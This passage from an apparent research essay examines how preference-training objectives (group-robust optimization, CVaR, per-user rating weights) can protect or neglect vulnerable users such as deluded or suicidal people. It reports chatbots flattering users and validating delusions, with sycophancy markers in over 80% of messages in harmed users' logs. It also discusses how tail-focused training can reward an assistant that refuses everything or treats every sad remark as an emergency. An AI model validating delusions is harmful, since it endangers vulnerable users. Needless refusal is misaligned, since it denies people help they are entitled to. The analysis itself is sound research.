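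The main experiment trained Gemma-2B, a small Google model, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with 309 to 712 questions per country. For each question, a country's most popular answer was the preferred response and a random other answer was the rejected one. Compared with the same training without group weights, the robust version had lower loss and higher accuracy for the worst-off country, and smaller differences between countries. It shifted weight to the two countries on which the model was least accurate at the start. Within each country, though, the method still treated only the most popular answer as preferred, so it did not account for the views of people who chose other answers.

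### Methods since 2024

Newer work has changed both the algorithms and the goal. Group relative policy optimization, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm unrelated to Ramesh and colleagues' method of the same abbreviation (GRPO), scores each response relative to others in the same batch. If one group's rewards usually fall between 6 and 8 and another's between 1 and 3, mixing them can make a very good response for the second group score poorly. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (Wang, Peters and colleagues, 2026) instead compares each response with the past rewards of the user's own preference group, which keeps the minority's preferences from being lost in training.

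Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, apply worst-case training to mixtures of goals instead of groups of people. They train one model to follow priorities given in the prompt, for instance 80% harmless and 20% helpful, while an adversary keeps shifting training toward the mixtures the model currently handles worst. This gave the best range of trade-offs on most of their tasks, in less than half the computing time of the fastest competing method. They leave open who should set the mixture for a user in crisis.

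A deeper change would define the worst-off group by how far it falls short of what it could get, rather than by its loss. Suppose that group A's loss is 1.0 and cannot go lower because its members disagree with one another, while group B's loss is 0.9 and could fall to 0.1. Helping group B would not reduce the largest loss, so a method that minimizes the largest loss can leave group B at 0.9. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) make this criticism of group robust preference optimization in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, and instead compare each group with the best that a single policy could do for it. Their measure, distortion, divides the welfare a group would get from its own best fixed mix of responses by the welfare it actually gets. A value of 1 means that the group does as well as it would under that mix.

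They tested their method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, using six overlapping groups based on traits such as age and expertise. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a standard method that learns one policy for everybody and 1.12 for serving the coffees at random. The standard method made the average drinker better off but left the worst-off group worse off than random serving would have. In a second test, an AI model rated six answers to a question about why the sky is blue. The worst-off group's average distortion was 1.07 with the new method, 1.36 with the standard one and 1.74 with random answers.

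All these experiments concern tastes, opinions and competing goals. None of the groups consisted of people in a suicidal crisis or with delusions, whose preferences may be a bad guide to what is good for them.

### When a better fit does more harm

Most of these methods measure how well a model fits each group's stated preferences, then improve the fit for the group where it is worst. This is the right approach when people want what is good for them. The poorer students in the college admissions example wanted to hear about the Pell Grant, and training for the worst-off group would put it back into the chatbot's advice. But if a deluded user prefers validation, improving the fit would make the model validate the delusion more.

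Suppose users write that their neighbors are sending them coded messages, and the assistant can either agree or gently question the idea. The belief is a delusion for 2% of these users, and 90% of them prefer agreement. The other 98% are only half serious, and 20% of them prefer agreement. Overall, 21.4% of the choices favor agreement, so an ordinary reward model gives the questioning response the higher score. The model's loss, under the formula used to fit reward models, is 0.50 for the majority and 1.41 for the deluded group. By this measure, the assistant serves the deluded users badly by questioning their delusion.

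| Training | Predicted preference for agreement among deluded users | Loss, deluded users | Loss, other users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21% | 1.41 | 0.50 |
| Worst-group, groups unknown to the model | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Exact fit to each group, groups known to the model | 90% | 0.33 | 0.50 |

If the model cannot tell the groups apart, the worst-group solution gives the deluded 2% about 43% of the weight, and the two responses get equal scores. If the prompt states the user's group, the model can fit both groups exactly, and it scores agreement higher for the people whom agreement endangers. The worst-off people are in greater danger than before, even though the worst group's loss has fallen by half or more.

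The training methods keep Rawls's focus on the worst-off but measure how well people's preferences are satisfied. Rawls would not have made this substitution, because he defined the worst-off as those with the smallest share of "primary goods", such as rights, opportunities and income, whether or not they are content.

Defenders of the worst-group view can reply that the objective works with any reward, including a wellbeing reward. That is correct, and it removes the incentive to validate delusions if the reward is accurate for deluded people. Write $w_g$ for the true welfare of group $g$ under some policy and $r_g$ for the measured reward, on the same scale. Then

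$$\min_g w_g\;\ge\;\min_g r_g-\max_g\,(r_g-w_g)$$

A high minimum reward guarantees high minimum welfare only to the extent that the reward does not overestimate any group's welfare. If deluded users report a wellbeing of 9 when their actual wellbeing is 2, they appear to be the best-served group, so worst-group training gives them less weight and does not protect them from the harms the reward fails to measure.

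A learned reward can keep rising after the true quality of the responses has begun to fall. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, try to allow for such errors. They consider all rewards within a certain distance of the learned one and minimize the largest regret, which is how far the policy falls short of the best policy for the same reward. This should help with modest errors. But if the learned reward scores a psychotic episode as a good week, the correct reward is probably outside that distance, and widening the distance enough to include it would also include many implausible rewards.

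### Small groups and noisy measurements

Even an accurate reward is hard to estimate for a rare group. InstructGPT's comparisons were based on 33,000 prompts. If those prompts had come from a cross-section of ChatGPT's users, and 7 in 10,000 of those users showed signs of psychosis or mania, about 23 of the prompts would have come from that group. A percentage based on 23 answers has a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

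Picking out the lowest-scoring group makes this problem worse, because that group is often just the unluckiest. Suppose an assistant serves 20 groups equally well, and each group's score has a standard error of 10 points. On average, the lowest score will be about 19 points below that group's true level, and training would then concentrate on a difference that does not exist. A group whose members answer at random causes a similar problem. No model can bring its loss below $\ln 2\approx0.69$, so if the other groups are easier to predict, the weight goes to a group that training cannot help.

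More data is the obvious solution, and theory gives an idea of how much is needed. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Flexible Sample Queries* (Bai, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best algorithms need a number of samples proportional to $m\log(m)/\varepsilon^2$ for $m$ groups and a tolerated error of $\varepsilon$. Going from 10 groups to 100 takes 20 times as many samples, and halving the error takes four times as many. The proof assumes convex losses, which have no misleading low points, but the losses of large neural networks are not convex. The paper's own algorithm lets the number of samples change from round to round, which would suit a company that depends on a few busy clinicians to label conversations. It also requires the company to be able to request a sample from any group it chooses, which for users in crisis means finding them and then asking for their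 data.

### Between the average and the minimum

A company can choose an objective between the average and the strict minimum. Ramesh and colleagues concede that their objective may be too conservative and offer a parameter that balances worst-case against average performance, though they leave open how to set it. *MPO* (2025) also connects averaging to the strict minimum, since choosing the least favorable weights in a weighted sum of rewards gives the max-min objective of Chakraborty and colleagues.

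Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, use a family of averages that runs from one extreme to the other. With scores $z_i$ and weights $\alpha_i$ that add up to 1, the family is

$$M_p=\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i z_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}$$

At $p=1$ this is the ordinary average. As $p$ falls, low scores count for more, and as $p$ approaches minus infinity, only the lowest score counts. Any value of $p$ below 1 gives a prioritarian ranking. The update described earlier raised 999,000 of a million users by 0.2 points and lowered the other 1,000 by 8. If everyone started at 9, every average in the family would be 9 before the update and would have the following values afterwards.

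| $p$ | Result after the update | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary average) | 9.19 | Release |
| −1 | 9.13 | Release |
| −2 | 8.84 | Reject |
| −5 | 3.97 | Reject |
| Minus infinity (minimum) | 1.00 | Reject |

Someone who gives moderate priority to the worst-off would still release this update. To reject it, they would have to give the worst-off much more priority, or use a wellbeing scale that already gives more weight to a ruined life, as defenders of the average recommend. Prioritarians and defenders of the average could therefore agree about almost every update, but for different reasons.

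A company could also set a floor for a protected group's welfare and pursue the average as long as the floor is met. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, maximize the whole population's utility under this condition. Their algorithm penalizes falling short of the floor and adjusts the penalty until the policy meets it. With a floor of 5 for the 1,000 users in the example, the update would fail however many other people it helped.

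A welfare floor is easier to explain to the public than an exponent, and it resembles how regulators treat drinking water or aircraft. Somebody still has to decide who is in the protected group and how to measure their welfare. If welfare is self-reported, a floor of 5 would have no effect on an assistant whose deluded users rate their lives at 9.

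## The case for penalizing the worst conversations

To protect a group in training, a company has to know or infer who belongs to it. On the third view, the company doesn't need this information, because it scores conversations and trains the assistant to do better in the lowest-scoring ones, whoever the user was. If a conversation with a man in a suicidal crisis went badly, it would be among those the assistant is trained to handle better, even if he had never mentioned his history.

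### Value-at-risk and CVaR

Two measures from finance make this precise. Let $Z$ be the score of a randomly chosen conversation, and let $\alpha$ be the fraction of conversations to look at, such as the worst 1%. Value-at-risk (VaR) is the score at the upper edge of that fraction, or the lowest score $z$ such that at least a fraction $\alpha$ of conversations score $z$ or less:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(Z)=\min\{z:\Pr(Z\le z)\ge\alpha\}$$

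Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average score within the worst fraction:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\mathbb{E}\big[Z\mid Z\le\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(Z)\big]$$

Suppose an assistant has 10,000 conversations. Of these, 9,900 go well and score +1, 90 go somewhat badly and score −1, and 10 do severe harm and score −20. The table's last column shows what happens if the severe cases are ten times as bad.

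| Measure | Severe harm scores −20 | Severe harm scores −200 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.961 | 0.781 |
| VaR, worst 1% | −1 | −1 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | −2.9 | −20.9 |
| CVaR, worst 0.1% | −20 | −200 |

The mean looks excellent in the first column and decent in the second. VaR is the same in both because it depends only on where the worst 1% begins. CVaR at 1% averages the 90 mild failures with the 10 severe failures, so it falls steeply as the severe failures get worse.

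In 2000, R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev found another way to write CVaR, which Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, express in terms of rewards:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\max_{\eta}\Big\{\eta-\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\eta-Z)_+\big]\Big\}$$

Here $\eta$ is a trial threshold. The term $(\eta-Z)_+$ is the shortfall, the amount by which a conversation's score falls below the threshold, or zero if it doesn't. $\mathbb{E}$ averages the shortfall over all conversations, and dividing by $\alpha$ multiplies that average by 100 at the 1% level. In the example, a threshold of −10 gives −11, a threshold of 2 gives −101.9, and any threshold from −1 to 1 gives the maximum, −2.9. An algorithm can therefore adjust the threshold and the assistant together, without knowing in advance where the worst 1% begins. The formula also works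 when scores are tied. The worst 0.5% consists of the 10 severe cases and 40 of the 90 mild ones, and the formula correctly gives −4.8.

Optimizing CVaR is also a kind of distributionally robust optimization. CVaR equals the lowest average an adversary could produce by reweighting the conversations, if no conversation may count for more than $1/\alpha$ times its usual weight. Because the adversary can shift weight to any conversations, rather than only between groups the company has defined as in group DRO, CVaR offers some protection even to groups that nobody has labeled.

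### What the tail leaves out

An assistant that politely refused every question might score 0 in all 10,000 conversations. Its CVaR would be 0, better than −2.9, although it would be useless. A weighted average of CVaR at 1% and the mean helps only if CVaR gets no more than about a quarter of the weight. Otherwise, the useless assistant still scores higher.

Constraining CVaR is safer. *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* (Tamar, Glassner and Mannor, 2014) notes that people in some fields maximize the average without letting CVaR fall below a chosen floor. Suppose a more careful assistant does no severe harm but has 300 mild failures instead of 90. Its mean is 0.94 and its CVaR at 1% is −1. With a floor of −1, the company would choose it over both the original and the useless one.

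Defenders of the average would also choose the careful assistant if they thought a severe harm should score below −41. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much to trust the scale. Experts often disagree about how severe a harm is, which is some reason to favor an objective that gives extra weight to the lowest-scoring conversations.

But the weight CVaR gives a harm depends on how many worse harms there are. If the assistant had 100 severe cases instead of 10, they would fill the worst 1% by themselves, and the mild failures would stop counting, though nothing had changed for the people who suffered those failures. This is hard to justify morally, and a prioritarian ranking does not have the same defect.

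### Learning from the worst cases

Tamar and colleagues also worked out how to train a policy to raise its CVaR. Write $\tau$ for an episode, such as a conversation, $R$ for its total reward, $\nu_\alpha$ for the VaR, and $\pi_\theta(\tau)$ for the probability that a policy with parameters $\theta$ gives the responses in it. The direction in which to change the parameters is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\mathbb{E}\big[(R-\nu_\alpha)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau)\;\big|\;R\le\nu_\alpha\big]$$

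The algorithm collects a batch of episodes, sorts them by reward and uses the reward at the edge of the worst fraction as a cutoff. It discards the episodes above the cutoff, then makes the assistant's behavior in each remaining episode less likely, in proportion to how far the reward fell below the cutoff. At the 1% level in the example, the cutoff is −1, so the mild failures get a weight of 0 and the severe ones a weight of −19.

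Ordinary reinforcement learning can compare rewards with any constant baseline. Here the baseline has to be the VaR, because changing the policy also moves the cutoff for the worst fraction. Tamar and colleagues give an example in which leaving out the VaR can cause an arbitrarily large error. They tested their method on a program that plays Tetris.

The method fails when the worst scores are tied. If the company has only thumbs-down ratings, a severe harm and a wrong recipe both score −1. Every conversation in the worst 1% then scores exactly at the cutoff, so all the weights are zero and the assistant learns nothing. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) proved how hard it is to escape such a tie in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*. If training targets the worst 5% of outcomes, the lowest quarter of outcomes are identical and each batch has 400 episodes, the chance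 of escaping within a million updates is below one in ten million.

"Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning" uses the term "blindness to success" for the failure to learn from good episodes when training uses only the worst ones, and illustrates it with a maze. The short route to the goal passes a spot where a guard sometimes demands a large payment, and the long route is safe. A program that learns only from its worst 5% of episodes trains only on those in which it met the guard or never reached the goal, so it may never learn from a successful trip by the long route. An assistant trained only on its worst conversations with suicidal users could have the same problem, because the algorithm would discard the conversations in which its replies helped.

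Greenberg and colleagues avoid this by training on whole batches at first, then gradually narrowing them to the worst fraction. They also make difficult conditions more common during training, which requires some control over those conditions.

### Experiments with language models

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, applied the gradual schedule to reinforcement learning from human feedback. They trained GPT-2 (117 million parameters) to continue film reviews in a positive tone and to continue Wikipedia comments and other web text without toxicity. They also trained GPT-J (6 billion parameters) on the film reviews. The rewards came from existing classifiers.

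On the reviews, GPT-2 wrote 128 continuations at each training step. The algorithm learned from all of them for the first 30 steps. It then dropped the best ones, about one more every two steps, until by step 185 of 194 it was using only the worst 52, or 40%. On the Wikipedia comments, it ended up using only the worst 20%. The team applied a standard reinforcement learning update to the remaining continuations, without the VaR baseline.

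The table compares the results with ordinary training. "Hardest prompts" are the most negative or toxic openings, and higher scores are better.

| Task and model | Prompts | Ordinary training | Risk-averse training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, GPT-2 | Hardest | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Wikipedia comments, GPT-2 | Hardest | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| Web text, GPT-2 | Hardest | 2.56 | 2.83 |
| Web text, GPT-2 (one run) | All | 4.29 | 4.58 |
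| Film reviews, GPT-J (one run) | Hardest | −1.51 | −1.11 |
| Film reviews, GPT-J (one run) | All | 1.01 | 1.24 |

Risk-averse training raised the scores on the hardest prompts and on average, but it made the text slightly less natural. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts real writing, rose from 44.3 to 47.4 for GPT-2 on the film reviews. The gain on those reviews is less certain than it looks, because GPT-2's scores varied by about 0.4 to 0.5 between runs.

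These results are for difficult inputs and provide little evidence about rare disasters. The worst 40% is also much broader than the tail that matters for vulnerable users. In the example of 10,000 conversations, CVaR over the worst 40% is 0.90, almost as high as the mean, and even over the worst 10% it is 0.61.

Liu and colleagues let the operator choose the level $\alpha$ after training by giving it to the assistant as an extra input. They also train a small second network to predict the threshold $\eta$ in the Rockafellar-Uryasev formula. Training covered levels from 10% to 90%. The main tests used Pythia-70M, an even smaller model than GPT-2, on film reviews, toxic web text and requests covering 19 categories of harm. The table shows harmlessness scores for the responses to those requests, averaged over the worst 20% or 80% of responses to each prompt.

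| Model | Worst 20% | Worst 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | −2.83 | −2.38 |
| Risk-averse training at the 90% level | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Risk-averse training at the 10% level | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| Separate model for each level tested | 8.58 | 9.21 |
| One adjustable model | 8.54 | 9.19 |

The adjustable model nearly matched the models trained for one level each. For vulnerable users, the more relevant result is that on this task the cautious model, trained at the 10% level, lost almost nothing on the broader measure, while the one trained at 90% did about three points worse on the worst fifth of its responses. Caution may have lowered scores more on the film reviews, where the cautious model scored 0.79 over the worst 80% of responses and the model trained for that level scored 0.91, but results varied by about 0.25 between runs.

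Liu and colleagues find the worst responses to each prompt separately and then average over prompts, whereas Chaudhary and colleagues find the worst responses in the whole batch. Suppose an assistant always scores +1 on 999 prompts and always scores −20 on one prompt from a deluded user. Because responses to the same prompt all score the same, the averaged CVaR equals the ordinary mean, 0.979. The pooled CVaR at the 1% level would be −1.1. Averaging over prompts therefore protects users from an occasional bad response, but does little for a user whom the assistant reliably harms, because that user's score is still averaged with everyone else's.

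There is also no accepted way to choose $\alpha$, which controls the level of caution. Liu and colleagues recommend that operators in high-stakes fields restrict users to a tested range, because users who can set $\alpha$ freely can also reduce the caution. Someone who enjoys having a delusion confirmed might well reduce it.

### Too few severe cases

At the levels that would matter, the algorithm has too few examples to learn from. A batch of 512 conversations from the example contains about 0.5 severe cases on average, and 60% of such batches contain none. The estimate of CVaR at 1% cannot fall below −1 in a batch without a severe case, and it is usually −4 or −5 in a batch with one. The true value is −2.9, so training swings between underestimating and overestimating the harm. If severe harm occurred in one conversation in a million, only about one batch in 2,000 would contain a severe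 case.

Success makes the shortage worse. As Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, point out, an algorithm directly lowers the probability of a bad response only when the model produces it. The better the model gets, the less often that happens. Their remedy is to train a second model to produce the bad responses and then make the main model less likely to give them. The second model aims at the distribution

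$$\sigma(y\mid x)\propto\pi(y\mid x)\,e^{-\beta r(x,y)}$$

where $\pi$ is the main model's policy, $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets how strongly to favor low rewards. With the scores from the example and $\beta=0.5$, severe cases would go from 0.1% of the sample to 97%.

The first test used one prompt and responses of at most two tokens (words or parts of words), short enough to calculate the probability of a bad response exactly. Ordinary training reduced that probability quickly and then stalled. The new method kept reducing it, with nearly the same average reward. In larger tests, on models with 135 million and about 1 billion parameters, the new method gave a better trade-off between average performance and very bad responses, even though the main model received only half as many updates for the same number of samples.

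But when training was far from finished, spending all the samples on ordinary updates worked better. Zhao and colleagues also expect difficulty with models that are already well behaved, because the second model would have few bad responses to learn from. The second model would also be dangerous if it leaked. The lowest rewards do not always mean harm. Nonsense and irrelevant answers scored poorly too, so the team set a strict cutoff for "bad".

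Importance sampling is a similar way to measure a rare harm. An evaluator samples responses from a model that misbehaves more often, then weights each one by its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the misbehaving one. If severe cases make up half of the new sample instead of 0.1%, each gets a weight of 0.002. With 512 samples, the standard error of the estimated rate falls from 0.14 percentage points, which is more than the rate itself, to about 0.004 percentage points.

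*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows how much ordinary tests can miss. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. After 10,000 tries per request, it had answered 74% of the requests harmfully at least once. With importance sampling, the team could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 responses. They also found that an innocent rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a good estimate for one wording doesn't reliably predict how the assistant will treat people who phrase the same thing differently.

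### Response, conversation or history

All these experiments with language models scored single pieces of text. Chaudhary and colleagues measured sentiment and toxicity. Liu and colleagues also measured harmfulness, and Zhao and colleagues relied mainly on general reward models. Angell and colleagues measured harmful answers, sycophancy and invented facts. None of them tested harm over a whole conversation or over months of use.

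Which cases count as the worst depends on whether we rank single conversations or users' whole histories. Suppose one user has 99 conversations that score +1 and one that scores −20, for a total of 79. Another has 100 conversations that each score −0.5, for a total of −50. The first user had the worst conversation, but the second has the worse history, even though none of the second user's conversations would come near the worst 0.1%. A slowly growing dependence on the assistant resembles the second case. Harm can also build up this way within a conversation, for example over forty mildly flattering replies.

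Scoring each user's whole history instead of single conversations captures more of the harm but makes learning harder. A hundred thousand conversations from a thousand users provide only a thousand histories, so the worst 1% is ten people. The algorithm must also identify which of several thousand replies caused the harm. Adding up the scores of individual replies may mismeasure the harm, since the fortieth reply that endorses a delusion could do far more harm than the first. Ranking by conversation can also distort the results, because one heavy user with 100 bad conversations could account for the entire worst 1% of 10,000 conversations.

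Once an episode has several steps, the company must also decide when to measure the risk. A static measure, like that of Tamar and colleagues, applies CVaR once, to the final total. A step-by-step measure applies it again at every turn, to the possible futures from that point on. Suppose 10% of conversations take a dark turn halfway through, and the rest end at 0. If the assistant carries on as usual after a dark turn, 10% of those conversations end at −20 and the others end at 0. If it switches to a cautious script, they all end at −5, because users feel brushed off.

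| CVaR over the worst 10% | Carry on | Switch to the script |
|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation starts | −2 | −5 |
| After a dark turn | −20 | −5 |

The static measure favors carrying on when applied before the conversation, but favors the script when applied again after the conversation turns dark. A company that follows the static plan therefore takes a risk with the people in trouble that it would reject if it looked at them alone. A step-by-step measure favors the script from the start, which seems closer to what a good counselor would do. But its caution compounds with each turn, so an assistant trained that way might treat every sad remark as an emergency. Taking the worst 10% twice in a row leaves the worst 1%, and doing so over ten turns can leave one case in ten billion.

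### Simulated users

Importance sampling also gets harder as conversations get longer, because the weights for successive replies multiply. Suppose each reply has an equal chance of being 1.5 times or 0.5 times as likely under the real model as under the misbehaving one. After 40 replies, a few conversations have very large weights and the rest have almost none. About 7,500 conversations sampled from the misbehaving model would then give as much information as one sampled directly from the real model.

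A further obstacle is that what the user writes depends on what the assistant has just said. Angell and colleagues suggest extending their method to conversations with a simulated user, usually another language model playing a person, but they have not tested this. Simulation would also give a company the control over conditions that Greenberg and colleagues need, which it lacks with real users. For example, it could make half of its simulated users suicidal and then weight those conversations down to match reality. OpenAI estimates that there are about 15 such users in 10,000 each week, so each of those conversations would get a weight of 0.003. If the true share were twice as high, the company would underestimate these users' contribution to the risk by half.

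A simulated user is also only as realistic as the model behind it. If the simulated user gives up a delusion after one gentle question, the assistant will learn that one gentle question is enough. A simulation also can't provide later evidence that a pleasant conversation did harm, such as a hospital admission a month afterward. Another model therefore has to score severity, and any harm it fails to detect won't be counted among the worst conversations. The company can also simulate only the kinds of crisis that someone has thought of, although the appeal of looking at the worst conversations was that nobody would have to list the people at risk beforehand.

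## The case for changing whose feedback counts

The people whose feedback trains an assistant are not a representative sample of its users. Someone who chats all day and rates most answers can supply hundreds of ratings, while someone hospitalized after a bad week may have supplied none. On the fourth view, this is the main problem. If the wrong people do most of the rating, the scores will mislead a company whether it looks at the mean, the worst-off group or the worst 1% of conversations, so it should fix the sample first.

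### Counting ratings or counting people

Suppose that user $u$ gives $n_u$ ratings, and write $\ell_{ui}$ for the reward model's error on the $i$-th of them. With $U$ users and $N$ ratings altogether, a company can minimize either of two averages:

$$L_{\text{rating}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{u=1}^{U}\sum_{i=1}^{n_u}\ell_{ui}\qquad\qquad L_{\text{user}}=\frac{1}{U}\sum_{u=1}^{U}\frac{1}{n_u}\sum_{i=1}^{n_u}\ell_{ui}$$

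The standard method, on the left, counts every rating equally. The method on the right averages each person's ratings first, then averages across people.

If 990 users give 2 ratings each and 10 users give 500 each, the ten heavy raters supply 5,000 of the 6,980 ratings, so 1% of the users have about 72% of the weight. Weighting each user equally cuts their share to 1%. If the heavy raters choose a flattering answer over a frank one 90% of the time, and everyone else does so 30% of the time, flattery gets 73% of the total weight when each rating counts equally and 31% when each user does. A reward model trained on the same data would therefore learn to favor flattery under the first method and frankness under the second.

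Harsanyi's argument from impartiality favors weighting each person equally rather than each rating. Behind his veil of ignorance, a person has the same chance of becoming each member of society. Under per-rating weighting, they would be 250 times as likely to become any given heavy rater as any given other rater. A person who spends five hours a day with an assistant does have more at stake in how it behaves, but a wellbeing reward is about how people's lives go, so each person's life should count equally.

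The usual objection to per-user weighting is that it wastes data. A formula from the statistician Leslie Kish gives the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted ratings that would estimate an average just as precisely. For ratings with weights $w_i$ it is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

In the example, a light user's rating has a weight of 1/2 and a heavy user's has a weight of 1/500. The formula gives $1{,}000^2/495\approx2{,}020$, down from 6,980, so the company seems to lose more than two thirds of its data.

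Most of this loss is an illusion, because Kish's formula treats the ratings as independent. Five hundred ratings from one person say a lot about that person and little about anyone else. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, proved a bound on how far a reward model's average error on its training data can be from its average error over the whole population. With $m$ raters who give $n$ ratings each, and $m$ large, the bound is roughly proportional to the square root of

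$$\frac{1}{m}\Big(\frac{W}{n}+B\Big)$$

where $W$ measures how much the error varies from one rating to the next by the same person, and $B$ how much it varies between people. More ratings per person shrink only the first term. If a company can afford a fixed number of ratings, the bound is smallest when each comes from a different person.

Between the two extremes, a company can cap each person's total weight or let it grow more slowly than their number of ratings. The table shows the results of several such rules for the 1,000 users. The last column shows how many ratings, each from a different person, would be as informative about the average user as the ratings weighted under each rule, assuming that 10% of the variation in ratings comes from differences between people.

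| Rule | Weight of the 10 heavy raters | Effective sample, ratings independent | Effective sample, 10% of variation between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every rating counts equally | 72% | 6,980 | 190 |
| Each person counts as at most 50 ratings | 20% | 3,030 | 1,300 |
| Each person's weight is the square root of their number of ratings | 14% | 2,640 | 1,650 |
| Each person counts as at most 20 ratings | 9% | 2,390 | 1,840 |
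| Every person counts equally | 1% | 2,020 | 1,830 |

On these figures, counting every rating equally is by far the least precise way to learn what the average user thinks. Per-user weighting is more precise whenever differences between people make up more than about 0.7% of the variation. A cap of 20 ratings is about as precise as per-user weighting and easier to add to an existing system.

### How concentrated use is

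Companies rarely publish how many ratings each user gives, so most of the evidence concerns use. One public source is WildChat, a collection of conversations that people agreed to share in return for free access to OpenAI's models. Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026), in *AI Fiction in the Wild*, found that 34% of its more than 570,000 English conversations asked for fiction, including role-play and erotica. Just 2% of the fiction users accounted for over 80% of these conversations. When the researchers kept only one conversation per user, fiction fell to 7.1%. A developer who trained on the raw collection would therefore prepare an assistant for a job that is a third storytelling, mainly because of a small number of enthusiasts. (The researchers had to estimate who was who from internet addresses and similar prompts, so these figures are approximate.)

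WildChat is an extreme case of uneven use. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, compared it with the conversations of about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot and concluded that it contains far too many power users. But Copilot use was also uneven, with most users active on only a few days and a long tail active on many. The same pattern appears in small groups. *Experiences from Integrating Large Language Model Chatbots into the Classroom* reports that 18 of the 214 students who used a course chatbot produced more than half of the activity.

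Hicke and Tomlinson's results suggest that heavy users are not just more experienced, so their ratings may not show what other users would want after more practice. People who went on to use Copilot heavily already sent more complex messages and did more professional tasks in their early conversations. The differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large as the changes in individual users over six months.

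Emotional conversations are even more concentrated. Phang and colleagues found that a small number of users produced a disproportionate share of them, even among very heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Most of the emotional signs they looked for were also 3 to 10 times as common in voice conversations as in text. A company that collected most of its ratings from typed conversations would therefore get little feedback on those in which people are most attached.

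Frequent users probably account for a larger share of ratings than of use, because they are also more inclined to rate. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 and found that daily users were more likely than others to have given a thumbs up or down. The association was weak, and the sample was mostly young early adopters.

### Meta's character chatbots

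The most detailed published account of a company's practice comes from Meta, whose users can create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company developed 15 versions of the model behind these characters, using real conversations to choose what to train on next.

Meta has too many conversations to use them all, so it takes a sample. It first filters for privacy and safety, then drops prompts that closely resemble one another, and finally adjusts the mix. At least 10% of the sample must be opening exchanges, and no character may supply more than 3% of the conversations, which keeps a few characters from dominating. The same reasoning would justify a limit on how much any one person can supply, but the published table of rules lists none. Dropping near-duplicates would limit how much of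 the sample comes from a user who asks for the same story every night, but it would do little about someone who talks to the characters for hours about everything in their life.

Heavy users have less say over which answers are rewarded. Meta's main reward came from paid annotators, and the team found models of user signals unsuitable as a direct reward. Heavy users can still influence which situations the assistant practices on. The choice of prompts can also skew the sample in other ways. Meta considered concentrating on the prompts where the assistant's answers scored worst, but longer conversations got lower scores whatever their quality, and this rule would have over-represented role-play and romance by a factor of four. The team instead chose prompts on which scores varied widely.

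Meta then judges each version in a seven-day A/B test with two measures:

$$\text{breadth}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bar{Y}_i\qquad\qquad\text{depth}=\frac{\sum_i S_i}{\sum_i A_i}$$

$\bar{Y}_i$ is the share of test periods, such as days, in which user $i$ engaged at all. $S_i$ is the user's total engagement, and $A_i$ is 1 if that total is above zero and 0 otherwise. Breadth weights every person equally. Depth is total engagement divided by the number of people who engaged, so it rises when the heaviest users engage more.

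Suppose the 1,000 users from the earlier example send as many messages as they gave ratings. Depth is then 6.98 messages per user. If the ten heavy users send 20% more messages, depth rises by 14%, but if the other 990 send 20% more, it rises by only 6%. Depth also rises by 8% if 100 of the light users stop using the product, because the calculation excludes people with no engagement. Breadth would fall when those users left, but it would not change if ten people who already chatted every day began to chat all night.

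Meta's best results were gains of 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. One version raised breadth by 4.5% and depth by 18.2%. Gains like these could come from everyone chatting a little longer or from a few people chatting much longer, and the two averages don't show which. Reporting the median and figures for the heaviest 1% of users alongside the mean would help distinguish the two cases.

### Vulnerable heavy users

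Giving each person's feedback equal weight is a difficult choice because some heavy users are the people most in danger. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Their logs contained 391,562 messages, an average of more than 20,000 per person. All 19 showed signs of delusional thinking, and more than 80% of the chatbots' messages had markers of sycophancy.

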